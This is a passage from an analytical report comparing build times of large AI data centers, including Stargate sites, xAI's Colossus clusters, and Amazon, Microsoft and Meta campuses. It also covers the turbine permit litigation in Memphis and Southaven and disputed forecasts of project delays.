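OpenAI and Oracle also negotiated to lease a site next to the eight buildings, which would have raised the total from 1.2 GW to about 2.1 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that they had dropped the plan after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

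Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". But according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Oracle defended the existing campus and a wider 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI in its rebuttal, and didn't address the expansion lease. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.

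Tom's Hardware gives several possible reasons for moving hundreds of megawatts. Winter weather had damaged cooling equipment and shut down part of the campus for several days, but this seems a weak reason for a move that large, especially as only two buildings were in operation. The Information reported that the real reason was that power would not be available for about a year. By then, Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, so Blackwell chips would be a generation old.

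Financing probably mattered at least as much as the wait for power, since most of OpenAI's other US sites won't have much power before mid-2027 either. The argument about chips isn't convincing, because a tenant whose building opens in 2027 can order Rubin chips, as Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* assumes Microsoft will.

Crusoe soon found another tenant. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the site and approached Meta about leasing it, reportedly to keep out chips from its rival AMD. On March 27, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the site instead. Microsoft's campus will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each and its own 900 MW power plant. News outlets had reported that OpenAI's expansion would be 600 MW, which was probably a rough figure for IT power.

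The change of tenant seems to have caused little delay. Crews started clearing the land in November 2025, while OpenAI was still the expected user. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI expects the two buildings to be operational in September and November 2027, 22 and 24 months after clearing began. Microsoft would get all 672 MW of IT power less than 20 months after announcing its deal, because work was already under way when it signed.

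Newer chips will also let the smaller site do more computing than the original campus. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1.48 million H100-equivalents, 45 percent more, with 18 percent less IT power.

### The other sites

Stargate has six other US sites and one in Abu Dhabi. The next table gives their planned facility power, except for Abu Dhabi, where the figure is IT power. Most dates are Epoch AI's estimates, and a dash means Epoch AI gives no date or power source.

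| Site | Clearing began | Power source | First building | Whole site | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas (2 GW) | August 2025 | On-site gas | August 2027 | November 2028 | Steel going up on three buildings, April 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas (1.2 GW) | September 2025 | Mostly on-site | Construction due October 2026 | December 2028 | Steel and roofing on the first building, March 2026 |
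| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (2.45 GW) | October 2025 | On-site fuel cells | — | December 2028 | Structural work, June 2026; no air permit in November |
| Saline Township, Michigan (1.4 GW) | December 2025 | Grid | — | December 2028 | Official groundbreaking, June 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (1.3 GW) | January 2026 | Grid | Third quarter of 2028 | December 2028 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 |
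| Lordstown, Ohio (under 0.3 GW) | Late 2025 | Probably grid | — | — | Some land cleared, February 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE (1 GW) | June 2025 | — | December 2026 | January 2028 | Two buildings partly built, November 2025 |

Four sites share a completion date of December 31, 2028, which for three of them includes an allowance of about a year for delays. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to one gigawatt at earlier sites. That would give Milam a date of about January 2028, but Epoch AI added a year because delays are more likely than early finishes.

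Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* likewise adds a year to the date in a stormwater permit. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy plans to supply full power in December 2027 but can take another year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. All three sites would take 25 to 27 months from land clearing without the extra year, which is slightly less than Abilene, and 37 to 39 months with it.

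The extra year seems justified at Project Jupiter, given its trouble with permits and its pipeline. For Port Washington, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes the December 2028 date from an environmental analysis and mentions no extra year. The data center directory Baxtel lists three buildings for the third quarter of 2028 and the fourth for the last quarter. Crews had half roofed two of the buildings within seven months of site clearing, so the buildings could well be ready on time. However, the power lines may not be in service until December 2028 or later.

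Shackelford has the most detailed schedule because Texas filings give a construction date for each of its ten buildings. Epoch AI allows six months after construction, so the first building would be operating 24 months after clearing began, compared with 16 months at Abilene. Six months may be too long, since Building 1 at Abilene took about three months from its first racks to full operation. Vantage, the developer, has promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, a little before the date in its filing. If it does, and the racks go in as fast as at Abilene, the building could be running in the spring of 2027.

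After that, Shackelford should open a building about every seven weeks on average, compared with every eight weeks at Abilene. Each Shackelford building has 140 MW of IT power, compared with 103 MW at Abilene, so Shackelford would add power capacity faster once it opened, despite its slower start.

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, calls its Milam project a "fast-build" site. Data Center Map's *Stargate Milam County* lists October 15 as the completion date for the first building, which has four data halls and an estimated cost of $470 million. That would be less than 13 months after clearing began. The building would still need racks and a power supply before it could train anything.

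OpenAI's own early dates were much more ambitious. In September 2025, it expected Milam and Lordstown to reach a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Lordstown is mainly a factory for AI servers and data center equipment, and its local government has since banned future data centers. Bisnow also gave 2026 as the expected delivery date for Project Jupiter, but the research firm Cleanview found that no walls or steel had gone up there by April 2026.

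Official ceremonies are also a poor guide to progress. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had broken ground at Saline on June 1, six months after crews began clearing the land.

The Abu Dhabi site may depend as much on chip exports as on construction. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that the first fifth of the campus was on schedule to open in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of IT power, will be operational in December 2026. But the latest detailed image is from November 2025, and a similar data center elsewhere in the country slipped by more than a year.

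Reported agreements with the US government would let G42, the Emirati company developing the site, or Oracle buy about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, roughly enough for the first 200 MW. If a gigawatt needs about 350,000 GPUs, as Nvidia expects in Ohio, filling the whole campus at that rate would take three and a half years. Epoch AI's date of January 2028 would be too early unless the US government allowed more exports.

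Together, the seven US sites should draw more than 9 GW, of which Abilene accounts for about 1.2 GW. OpenAI has since added a 10 GW campus to its plans, which would be larger than the seven sites combined. It leased the campus from SB Energy in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

### What saved time

The prepared site at Abilene probably saved the most time. If Crusoe had started with an empty field and ordered a large transformer the day it began clearing, then at the average wait of 29 months, the transformer would have arrived at the end of October 2026, when the eighth building was nearly ready. Instead, the substation for the first building was in place two years before land clearing began.

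OpenAI saved that time because other companies had already done the early work on the site. Counted from the 2022 substation, Abilene took between four and five years, consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure of more than four years for a project that starts on bare land. Probably few sites in Texas had a spare 200 MW substation and a 1.2 GW connection on the way, so OpenAI can't save the same time everywhere.

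Opening the campus one or two buildings at a time gave OpenAI a lot of computing before the campus was finished, though it didn't speed up completion. By November 1, 2026, Building 1 had been running for 13 months, Building 2 for 10, Buildings 3 and 4 for about 5 each, and Buildings 5 and 6 for nearly 2 each. Together that is about 37 building-months, the same as running all eight buildings for 4.7 months. OpenAI could train GPT-6 Astra on part of the campus without waiting for the rest.

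Repeating the same design didn't make each building faster to build. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing, and Epoch AI estimates about the same for Buildings 3 and 4. The last two buildings took 19 or 20 months from the start of the second phase. Crusoe saved time by working on six buildings at once, which required thousands of workers, but each building still took months to fit out after its roof was on.

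On-site gas probably helped less at Abilene than its prominence suggests. Oracle has described the 350 MW plant as backup for a campus that mainly uses the grid. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during a 2025 visit, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Both could be true if the turbines supplied power while the larger substation was unfinished. However, the plant can supply less than a third of the full campus's power, so most of the later buildings had to wait for the grid connection.

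Shackelford will be a better test of whether a site can avoid the wait for a grid connection, because the plan is to power it entirely with gas-fired generation on site. If the first building has power when Vantage hands it over, OpenAI will have avoided that wait without using a substation left over from an earlier project.

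## Colossus and the campuses of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

xAI has already built two large clusters without waiting for the grid. When it was planning the first one, in 2024, utilities gave it dates that were years away, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. It brought mobile gas generators to an empty factory in Memphis instead, and on September 2, 2024, Musk announced that Colossus 1 was online with 100,000 H100s.

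Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since built much larger campuses, and they saved time on different steps.

### What the 122 days cover

Counting back Musk's figure of 122 days from his post gives a start date of about May 3, 2024. That is surprisingly early, because Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI did not select the Memphis site until June.

xAI may have privately chosen the factory by early May. The count may also include the search for a site, or start when xAI raised $6 billion that month. In any of these cases, it covers more than the work inside the building. Cleanview counts four months from the arrival of the first generators, but it also dates their arrival to June, which leaves only about three months.

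The build's end date is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. The GPUs are in four halls of 25,000, so the first hall was probably running three weeks before the whole cluster.

Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, traces to Nvidia both the 122-day figure and the claim that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19 days probably apply only to the first hall. If that hall was training by August 11, the first rack arrived by about July 23, roughly 80 days into the 122. xAI would then have spent about two thirds of the time preparing for the computers and the rest installing them.

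The lead time may have ended later than September 2. Musk didn't say in his post that all 100,000 GPUs were working on one training job, and Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI didn't design the four halls to run as a single system. Rumors are weak evidence, but a cluster this size usually needs another one to three months before it can sustain a full-scale run. The lead time was therefore probably five to seven months, still far shorter than for any other cluster of its size at the time whose dates are public.

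xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Counting from September 2, the expansion would have finished in early December. Epoch AI doesn't credit Colossus 1 with 200,000 H100-equivalents until February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000. xAI may have started its second count some time after the first one ended, or Epoch AI may have found evidence of the new chips only after they had been running for a while.

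### What was already in Memphis

xAI leased a former Electrolux appliance factory, which probably saved about six months of construction. The factory was also close to a large gas main, which could feed the generators, and a 1.1 GW power station stands across the street.

xAI also got its chips quickly. Hetzner writes that it took AI chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Few other AI companies have a sister company with spare GPUs. At the usual wait for H100s in early 2024, a company that ordered them in May might have received its first racks about when Colossus 1 was finished.

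The factory's grid connection was much too small. Officials at Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, estimated that Colossus 1 would draw up to 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per GPU. In July 2024, the site had 8 MW, enough for about 5,000 GPUs. The local substation could deliver up to 50 MW, enough for about 33,000 GPUs, so two thirds of the cluster would still have depended on generators.

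MLGW and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional grid, approved a first 150 MW for the site, some through the existing substation and the rest through a new one. By May 2025, MLGW was supplying all 150 MW, according to Cleanview. The generators therefore let the full cluster start running up to eight months earlier. They probably saved less time on the first hall, which the existing substation could have powered on its own.

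xAI requested another 150 MW, which required a second new substation, and agreed to let the utility reduce its supply when the grid is under strain. Cleanview judges from satellite images that this substation is also finished. At the peak, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site. By May 2026, 12 remained, with about 198 MW of capacity, so Colossus 1 now has roughly 500 MW of power in all.

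### Colossus 2

xAI used the same approach at its second site, a few miles away. It bought an existing building of about a million square feet, which dated from 2023, and the site of a former power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Turbines in Southaven supply the data center through xAI's own power lines. Unlike Colossus 1, Colossus 2 had no utility power at all as of May 2026.

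Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite and drone images to date the work, along with the S-1, the filing SpaceX made with US regulators before selling shares to the public. SpaceX had merged with xAI in February 2026.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | Months since clearing began |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Crews start clearing land beside the building | 0 | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers in place, turbines not fully connected | 0 | 6.3 |
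| October 19, 2025 | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200 chips | 239 MW | 7.7 |
| January 13, 2026 | More cooling under construction | 239 MW | 10.5 |
| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300 chips | 490 MW | 13.2 |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips | 946 MW | 15.5 |
| Late November 2026 | Latest estimate | 1,246 MW | 21 |
| February 25, 2027 | Third building complete (projection) | 1,531 MW | 24 |

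Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power less than 16 months after site clearing began, about as long as the first building at Abilene took to open.

The figure for June is less certain than the two before it. In its filing, SpaceX described the extra 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion. To check whether xAI had installed them on time, Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates are slightly below 946 MW, but the gap is well within their usual error. They show that the site could run the chips, though not that every rack was installed.

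SpaceX gives a much shorter build time. According to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, the company's filing puts the time to bring the first cluster online at 122 days for Colossus 1 and 91 days for Colossus 2. If Colossus 2's first cluster came online on October 19, the 91 days began on July 20, nearly five months after crews started clearing land. The turbines weren't fully connected on September 8, so even with an earlier online date, the count can't start much before June 9. SpaceX's figure therefore leaves out at least three months of construction.

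SpaceX compares its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land. But xAI had a finished building at both sites, and the build time for Colossus 2 leaves out the early work. Measured from land clearing, the first cluster took 7.7 months, still about a third of the benchmark time, for more than twice the power.

At least part of the site was training a model by May 2026, about seven months after the first cluster started up. In the filing, which became public that month, SpaceX says that Grok 5, xAI's next large model, "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX doesn't say how many of the chips the training job used.

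### Musk's gigawatt

In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power on January 13. Even with a high ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.4, facility power would have been only about 335 MW.

Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the cooling equipment, and two other pieces of evidence support it. SpaceX's filing lists about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster and 220 MW for the second, so the two together would fall well short of a gigawatt. The site also lacked the electricity for a gigawatt. According to a lawsuit over the turbines, their capacity at the end of 2025 was 495 MW or a little more, and there was no grid connection to make up the difference.

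Musk may have been describing what xAI had ordered or planned. According to Epoch AI's figures, the site passed a gigawatt of facility power between April 6 and June 15, and a gigawatt of IT power between mid-June and late November. Musk's claim was therefore at least three months early for facility power and at least five months early for IT power.

### What the speed cost

SpaceX is renting and buying turbines for Colossus 2. In the first quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for $925 million of turbines through 2029, and in April it agreed to pay about $2 billion more for mobile turbines and related equipment. It has also ordered five large turbines, with a combined capacity of 1.9 GW, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan.

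These sums look small beside the income from the chips. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, after a cheaper introductory period. The mobile turbines cost $2 billion, less than two months of those payments. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but the potential income explains why xAI would rather buy inefficient generators than wait for a utility.

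The buildings may have been cheap. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the S-1 put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and it puts the industry benchmark at roughly four times that. The figure clearly leaves out the chips, since Epoch AI estimates the total cost of the first cluster at $9.1 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. It may also leave out the rented turbines. SpaceX removed the figure from later versions, so it is weak evidence that building fast also saves money.

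Another company would struggle to copy the method on the same scale. xAI has reserved about 1,140 MW of turbines from the rental company Solaris, two thirds of the company's order book. A competitor that wanted to rent a gigawatt of turbines at the same time would have had to find another supplier or wait.

### Turbine permits in Memphis

xAI ran its temporary turbines in Memphis without the usual air permits. More than 30 of them operated under a 364-day exemption, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines, ten months after Colossus 1 had come online.

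The civil rights organization NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit on July 16 (NAACP, 2025). Their lawyers, from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), argued that the temporary turbines had operated illegally. The air pollution control board rejected the appeal by six votes to one.

The exemption saved far more time than a quick permit could have. If xAI had waited until July 2025 to start any turbines, the grid would have powered the original 100,000 GPUs before the turbines did.

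### Turbine permits in Southaven

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines at Southaven wouldn't need permits either. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). xAI installed 27 of them between August and December.

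xAI did apply for a permit for a permanent plant, and in March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 turbines (Mississippi Free Press, *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*) with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. xAI hadn't installed any of them by mid-May, seven months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 started up. Without the temporary turbines, that cluster would have stood idle for at least those seven months, unless xAI had obtained a permit much earlier.

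SELC appealed the permanent permit on April 9 (SELC, 2026). It argued that xAI had failed to show that the plant's pollution wouldn't harm air quality. The Memphis area already fails federal smog standards, so SELC also argued that the state should have required offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other sources nearby.

Five days later, the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over the temporary turbines. It alleges that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source of pollution in areas with clean air. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

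xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. Mississippi's regulator confirmed 46, Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, and there were 69 by the end of July. The plant can now emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, and its figure is for what the turbines could emit, which may be well above what they do emit.

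On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. That is probably true of Colossus 2, which had no other source of power.

### The federal government joins the case

The US Justice Department asked the court on June 15 to let it join the lawsuit and end it. It argued that only the executive branch can decide how to enforce federal law, and that the case threatened national security because the military uses Grok. A Defense Department official said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

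Judge Debra Brown hadn't issued a written ruling by September 18, so the government appealed as though she had refused. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the appeals court declined to pause the case and Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but couldn't end it. She wrote that the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when regulators don't enforce the law. A federal or state agency can prevent such a suit by bringing its own case in court and pursuing it diligently, but neither had done so.

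Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, again asking the court to declare that the lawsuit can't go ahead over its objection. Mississippi's governor supported the claim in a letter, warning that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but ruled that this didn't bind the court. She wrote that the turbines aren't mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

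The ruling still removes one of xAI's main defenses. The EPA had also ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, although the agency has brought no enforcement case against xAI. As of late October, Brown hadn't decided whether to grant the preliminary injunction.

### How much the dispute could cost

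xAI agreed with Mississippi's regulator in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines as the permanent plant starts up (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The removal will take about a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. If xAI keeps to that schedule, the last of them will leave around July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived.

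The company also faces $6.1 million in state fines over data center construction in Mississippi. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in late October it was seeking a single settlement with the regulators. Anthropic's monthly payment works out to more than $6.1 million every four hours, so fines of this size are unlikely to persuade an AI company to wait for a permit.

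The NAACP's lawsuit could be more expensive. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation a day and imposed the maximum penalty, a year of operation would cost $1.2 billion. Courts often impose much less than the maximum, and even the full amount would equal about one month of Anthropic's payments.

An injunction would be far worse for xAI than a penalty. If Brown ordered the temporary turbines to stop before enough permanent ones were running, xAI would have to shut down much of Colossus 2. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The risk falls as xAI switches on more permanent turbines, so the length of the court case matters almost as much as its result. By the end of October, Colossus 2 had been running for a year.

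### Amazon's New Carlisle

Amazon saved time at New Carlisle by using the same fairly small building design many times. Amazon says the first seven buildings were running within seven months of the start of construction. Epoch AI puts the campus's computing capacity at zero on May 10 and about 300,000 H100-equivalents on June 23, so nine months is a safer figure for the time from the start of construction to first operation.

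If all of that capacity was in seven buildings, each held about 43,000 H100-equivalents, a third as much as a building at Abilene. Small buildings let Amazon bring computing online in small steps, and crews can move from one to the next. But a large training job has to run across many buildings, which requires installing more links.

Amazon also had its own Trainium chips, so it could fill its first buildings without waiting for Nvidia to fix the GB200's faults.

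Amazon's campus had only about 300,000 H100-equivalents when it became "fully operational" in October 2025. The total rose to about 470,000 in December, 690,000 in March 2026 and 820,000 in June. The October milestone therefore marked the completion of a first phase.

If New Carlisle used as much power per unit of computing in March 2026 as in late November, it had about 875 MW of IT power in March. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.2 between facility and IT power for hyperscalers, its facility power would have been 1,050 MW. The site therefore probably passed a gigawatt of facility power around March, 18 months after construction began, and a gigawatt of IT power around June.

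That is only slightly slower than Colossus 2, even though Amazon started with farmland instead of a finished building. However, the count leaves out the time Amazon spent securing land and power. A company loses little by waiting for those steps at one site if it can build at another in the meantime.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft's Fairwater sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin use very large buildings. The first building near Atlanta was running by October 14, 2025, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times as many as one of Amazon's first buildings. The building briefly made the site the largest AI data center in the world.

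No further capacity had opened there by mid-February 2026. Epoch AI expected the total to double in June, and by late November the site had 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 MW of IT power. At a ratio of 1.2 between facility power and IT power, that is about 760 MW of facility power. Epoch AI had originally expected the site to reach a gigawatt in March.

The Wisconsin site had no computing capacity on January 28, 2026 and about 450,000 H100-equivalents on April 16. Epoch AI expects that capacity to double by February 2027. If its chips use as much power as those near Atlanta, the site would then have about 740 MW of IT power and nearly 900 MW of facility power.

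A large building makes a training cluster easier to connect, because hundreds of thousands of chips can communicate within it. But Microsoft gets no computing capacity until most of the building is ready, and a late transformer or a failed cooling test would delay much more capacity at a Fairwater site than at New Carlisle.

Microsoft can wait for such a large building because it has many other data centers to use in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, its site in Goodyear, Arizona, had about 210,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025, before either Fairwater site was running. The same wait would be much more damaging for a company with only one campus.

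### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta put some of the computers at Prometheus, its Ohio campus, in tents. Using a tent instead of a steel frame, walls and roof could save about four months if the electrical and cooling equipment is ready early.

The equipment seems to have been ready. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had no capacity on September 20, 2025, 92,000 H100-equivalents on October 14, 410,000 in mid-January and 760,000 at the end of May, an average gain of about 90,000 a month. Colossus 2 added about 106,000 a month over a similar period, and New Carlisle about 43,000 a month in its first year. Part of Prometheus's expansion was in ordinary buildings, so the tents don't fully explain its speed.

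Growth then stopped or nearly stopped. Epoch AI had expected Prometheus to have 840,000 H100-equivalents in late August and about a million in October, but its estimate in late November was only 770,000. So the site still hadn't reached the one gigawatt that Epoch AI had forecast for May. The tents had helped Meta open the campus quickly, but they didn't prevent delays to the rest of it.

Tents also probably protect the equipment less well from storms and heat than concrete buildings do, and Meta may have to replace them much sooner. These drawbacks matter less for chips that will be out of date in five years than for the electrical equipment, which should last for decades.

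Meta is taking a slower approach at Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, which will have dedicated power plants. Epoch AI's record of the site begins on December 20, 2024, with no computing capacity. Work probably began around then, because the first zero-capacity entry for most of the Stargate sites matches the start of land clearing. Epoch AI expected Hyperion still to have no capacity at the start of December 2026, nearly two years later.

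Hyperion is projected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now. Even if its chips used a third as much power per unit of computing as those at Prometheus, the campus would need more than a gigawatt of IT power.

New power plants make sense for a campus as large as Hyperion. Rented turbines would use much more fuel, and supplying several gigawatts would take well over a hundred of them. But Meta cannot use most of the site until the plants are ready. That wait is easier to accept because Prometheus provides computing in the meantime.

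### Start dates, first operation and one gigawatt

The table uses facility power for the gigawatt milestone because Epoch AI's forecasts do. Months in brackets count from the start date, and a dash means Epoch AI's computing record gives no reliable start date. Some of the costs are judgments about drawbacks that the companies haven't quantified.

xAI's advantage is largest at first operation. New Carlisle took about a month longer than Colossus 2 to reach that point, despite starting without a building, but it already had slightly more computing capacity when it did. Abilene took about 29 months to reach a gigawatt, so the two fastest sites reached a gigawatt in little more than half the time.

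| Site | Start of work | First operation | One gigawatt of facility power | Step shortened | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | About May 2024, by Musk's count | August 2024 (3) | Not planned; about 0.5 GW available | Building, power and chip delivery | Inefficient generators and a permit dispute |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | April to June 2026 (13 to 16) | Building and power | Billions of dollars of turbines, and a lawsuit that could stop them |
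| New Carlisle | September 2024 | June 2025 (9) | About March 2026 (18) | Construction, through small repeated buildings | More links between buildings |
| Fairwater Atlanta | — | By October 2025 | Not reached by late November 2026 | Connecting the cluster, through very large buildings | No computing until a large building is ready |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | — | Between January and April 2026 | After February 2027, on current projections | Connecting the cluster, through very large buildings | No computing until a large building is ready |
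| Prometheus | — | By October 2025 | Not reached by late November 2026 | Shell, through tents | Probably less protection and a shorter life |
| Hyperion | Probably December 2024 | After December 2026 | By January 2028 (37), projected | None so far | A long wait, in return for permanent power |

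## How often announced dates are missed, and which steps cause it

The best-documented campuses are the ones that opened, so they are a poor guide to how often developers miss their dates. The most quoted figures come from the research firm Sightline Climate. In February 2026, it reported that 26 percent of the projects due in 2025 were late, and predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would also be late. SemiAnalysis thinks the prediction is based on bad data.

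### Sightline's count

Sightline tracked 777 data centers of more than 50 MW, totaling 190 GW, that developers had announced since the start of 2024. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that about 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction in February, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so projects that hadn't started by February had little chance of opening by December.

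OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) reports that, of 110 projects Sightline Climate looked at for 2025, 26 percent were delayed and another 10 percent "quietly shifted" their opening dates. Sightline Climate (2026), however, applies the same 26 percent to capacity instead of projects. The share of projects delayed and the share of capacity delayed can differ a lot. If nine projects of 100 MW open on time and one of 1,100 MW is late, 10 percent of the projects are late but 55 percent of the capacity is.

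Sightline's public summary doesn't define a delay either. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes the 26 percent as data centers that developers did not complete in 2025. By that definition, a project due in December that opened in January counts the same as one that opened two years late. Some of the delayed projects may never open. Olivia Wang, who wrote Sightline's report, told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, about 1 percent of its sample, but the true number is probably higher.

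The 2026 figure is an extrapolation from 2025. Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that the 2026 projects would probably do worse, because developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

That is plausible, but the forecast doesn't fit Sightline's own construction figure. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time. Only 5 GW was under construction, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to go from no visible construction to opening in ten months. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed a lot of construction.

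### SemiAnalysis's objection

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline had missed a lot of construction. They were responding to news articles that used Sightline's US figures of 12 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. According to their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, excluding leased buildings.

They also think that Sightline's sample leans toward big announcements by inexperienced developers. Energy Abundance, for example, said the first 300 MW of its 5 GW Data City campus would launch in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a data center developer and a customer. SemiAnalysis assumes that projects like these will open in 2028 or later, if at all.

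SemiAnalysis also points to how little its own forecast for 2026 changed in six months (about 1 percent for hyperscalers' own sites and under 5 percent for leased ones). These small revisions are compatible with Sightline's high rate of delay, because a forecast can already allow for late projects. If developers announce ten buildings for 2026 and a forecaster correctly expects six to open that year, the forecast is accurate even though developers missed 40 percent of their announced dates.

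Epoch AI's records, though only a partial check, suggest that Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction for 2026 was too low. Between Sightline's report and late November, the five largest AI campuses in the US added about 2.7 GW of IT power, or roughly 3.5 GW of facility power. Most of that was already under construction in February. Sightline's figure would therefore leave only about 1.5 GW for the rest of the world, which is hard to believe.

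SemiAnalysis is therefore probably right that 5 GW was too low, but its comparison may exaggerate the error. Its hyperscaler figure may include buildings due after 2026, while Sightline's covers only those due that year. Sightline also leaves out projects announced before 2024, and some of the largest sites are older, such as Meta's Prometheus, where crews began clearing land in 2022.

Both firms sell this kind of data. Sightline's clients include utilities such as Southern Company, while SemiAnalysis sells to technology companies and investors. Sightline tracks which projects are real, so a high rate of delay is good publicity for it, and SemiAnalysis benefits similarly when its forecasts hold steady. SemiAnalysis also cites as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June that prediction could be checked only against CoreWeave's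 own guidance because the year had not ended.

A list of every project due in 2026, fixed at the start of the year, would settle most of the dispute. It would record each project's announced date, the capacity due that year, and whether the developer had land, power, permits and a building under way. Anyone could then calculate the rate of delay separately for serious projects and for those that existed only on paper. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes a dataset that could help, which compares the progress of more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021 with their original plans.

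### What is known about 2026 so far

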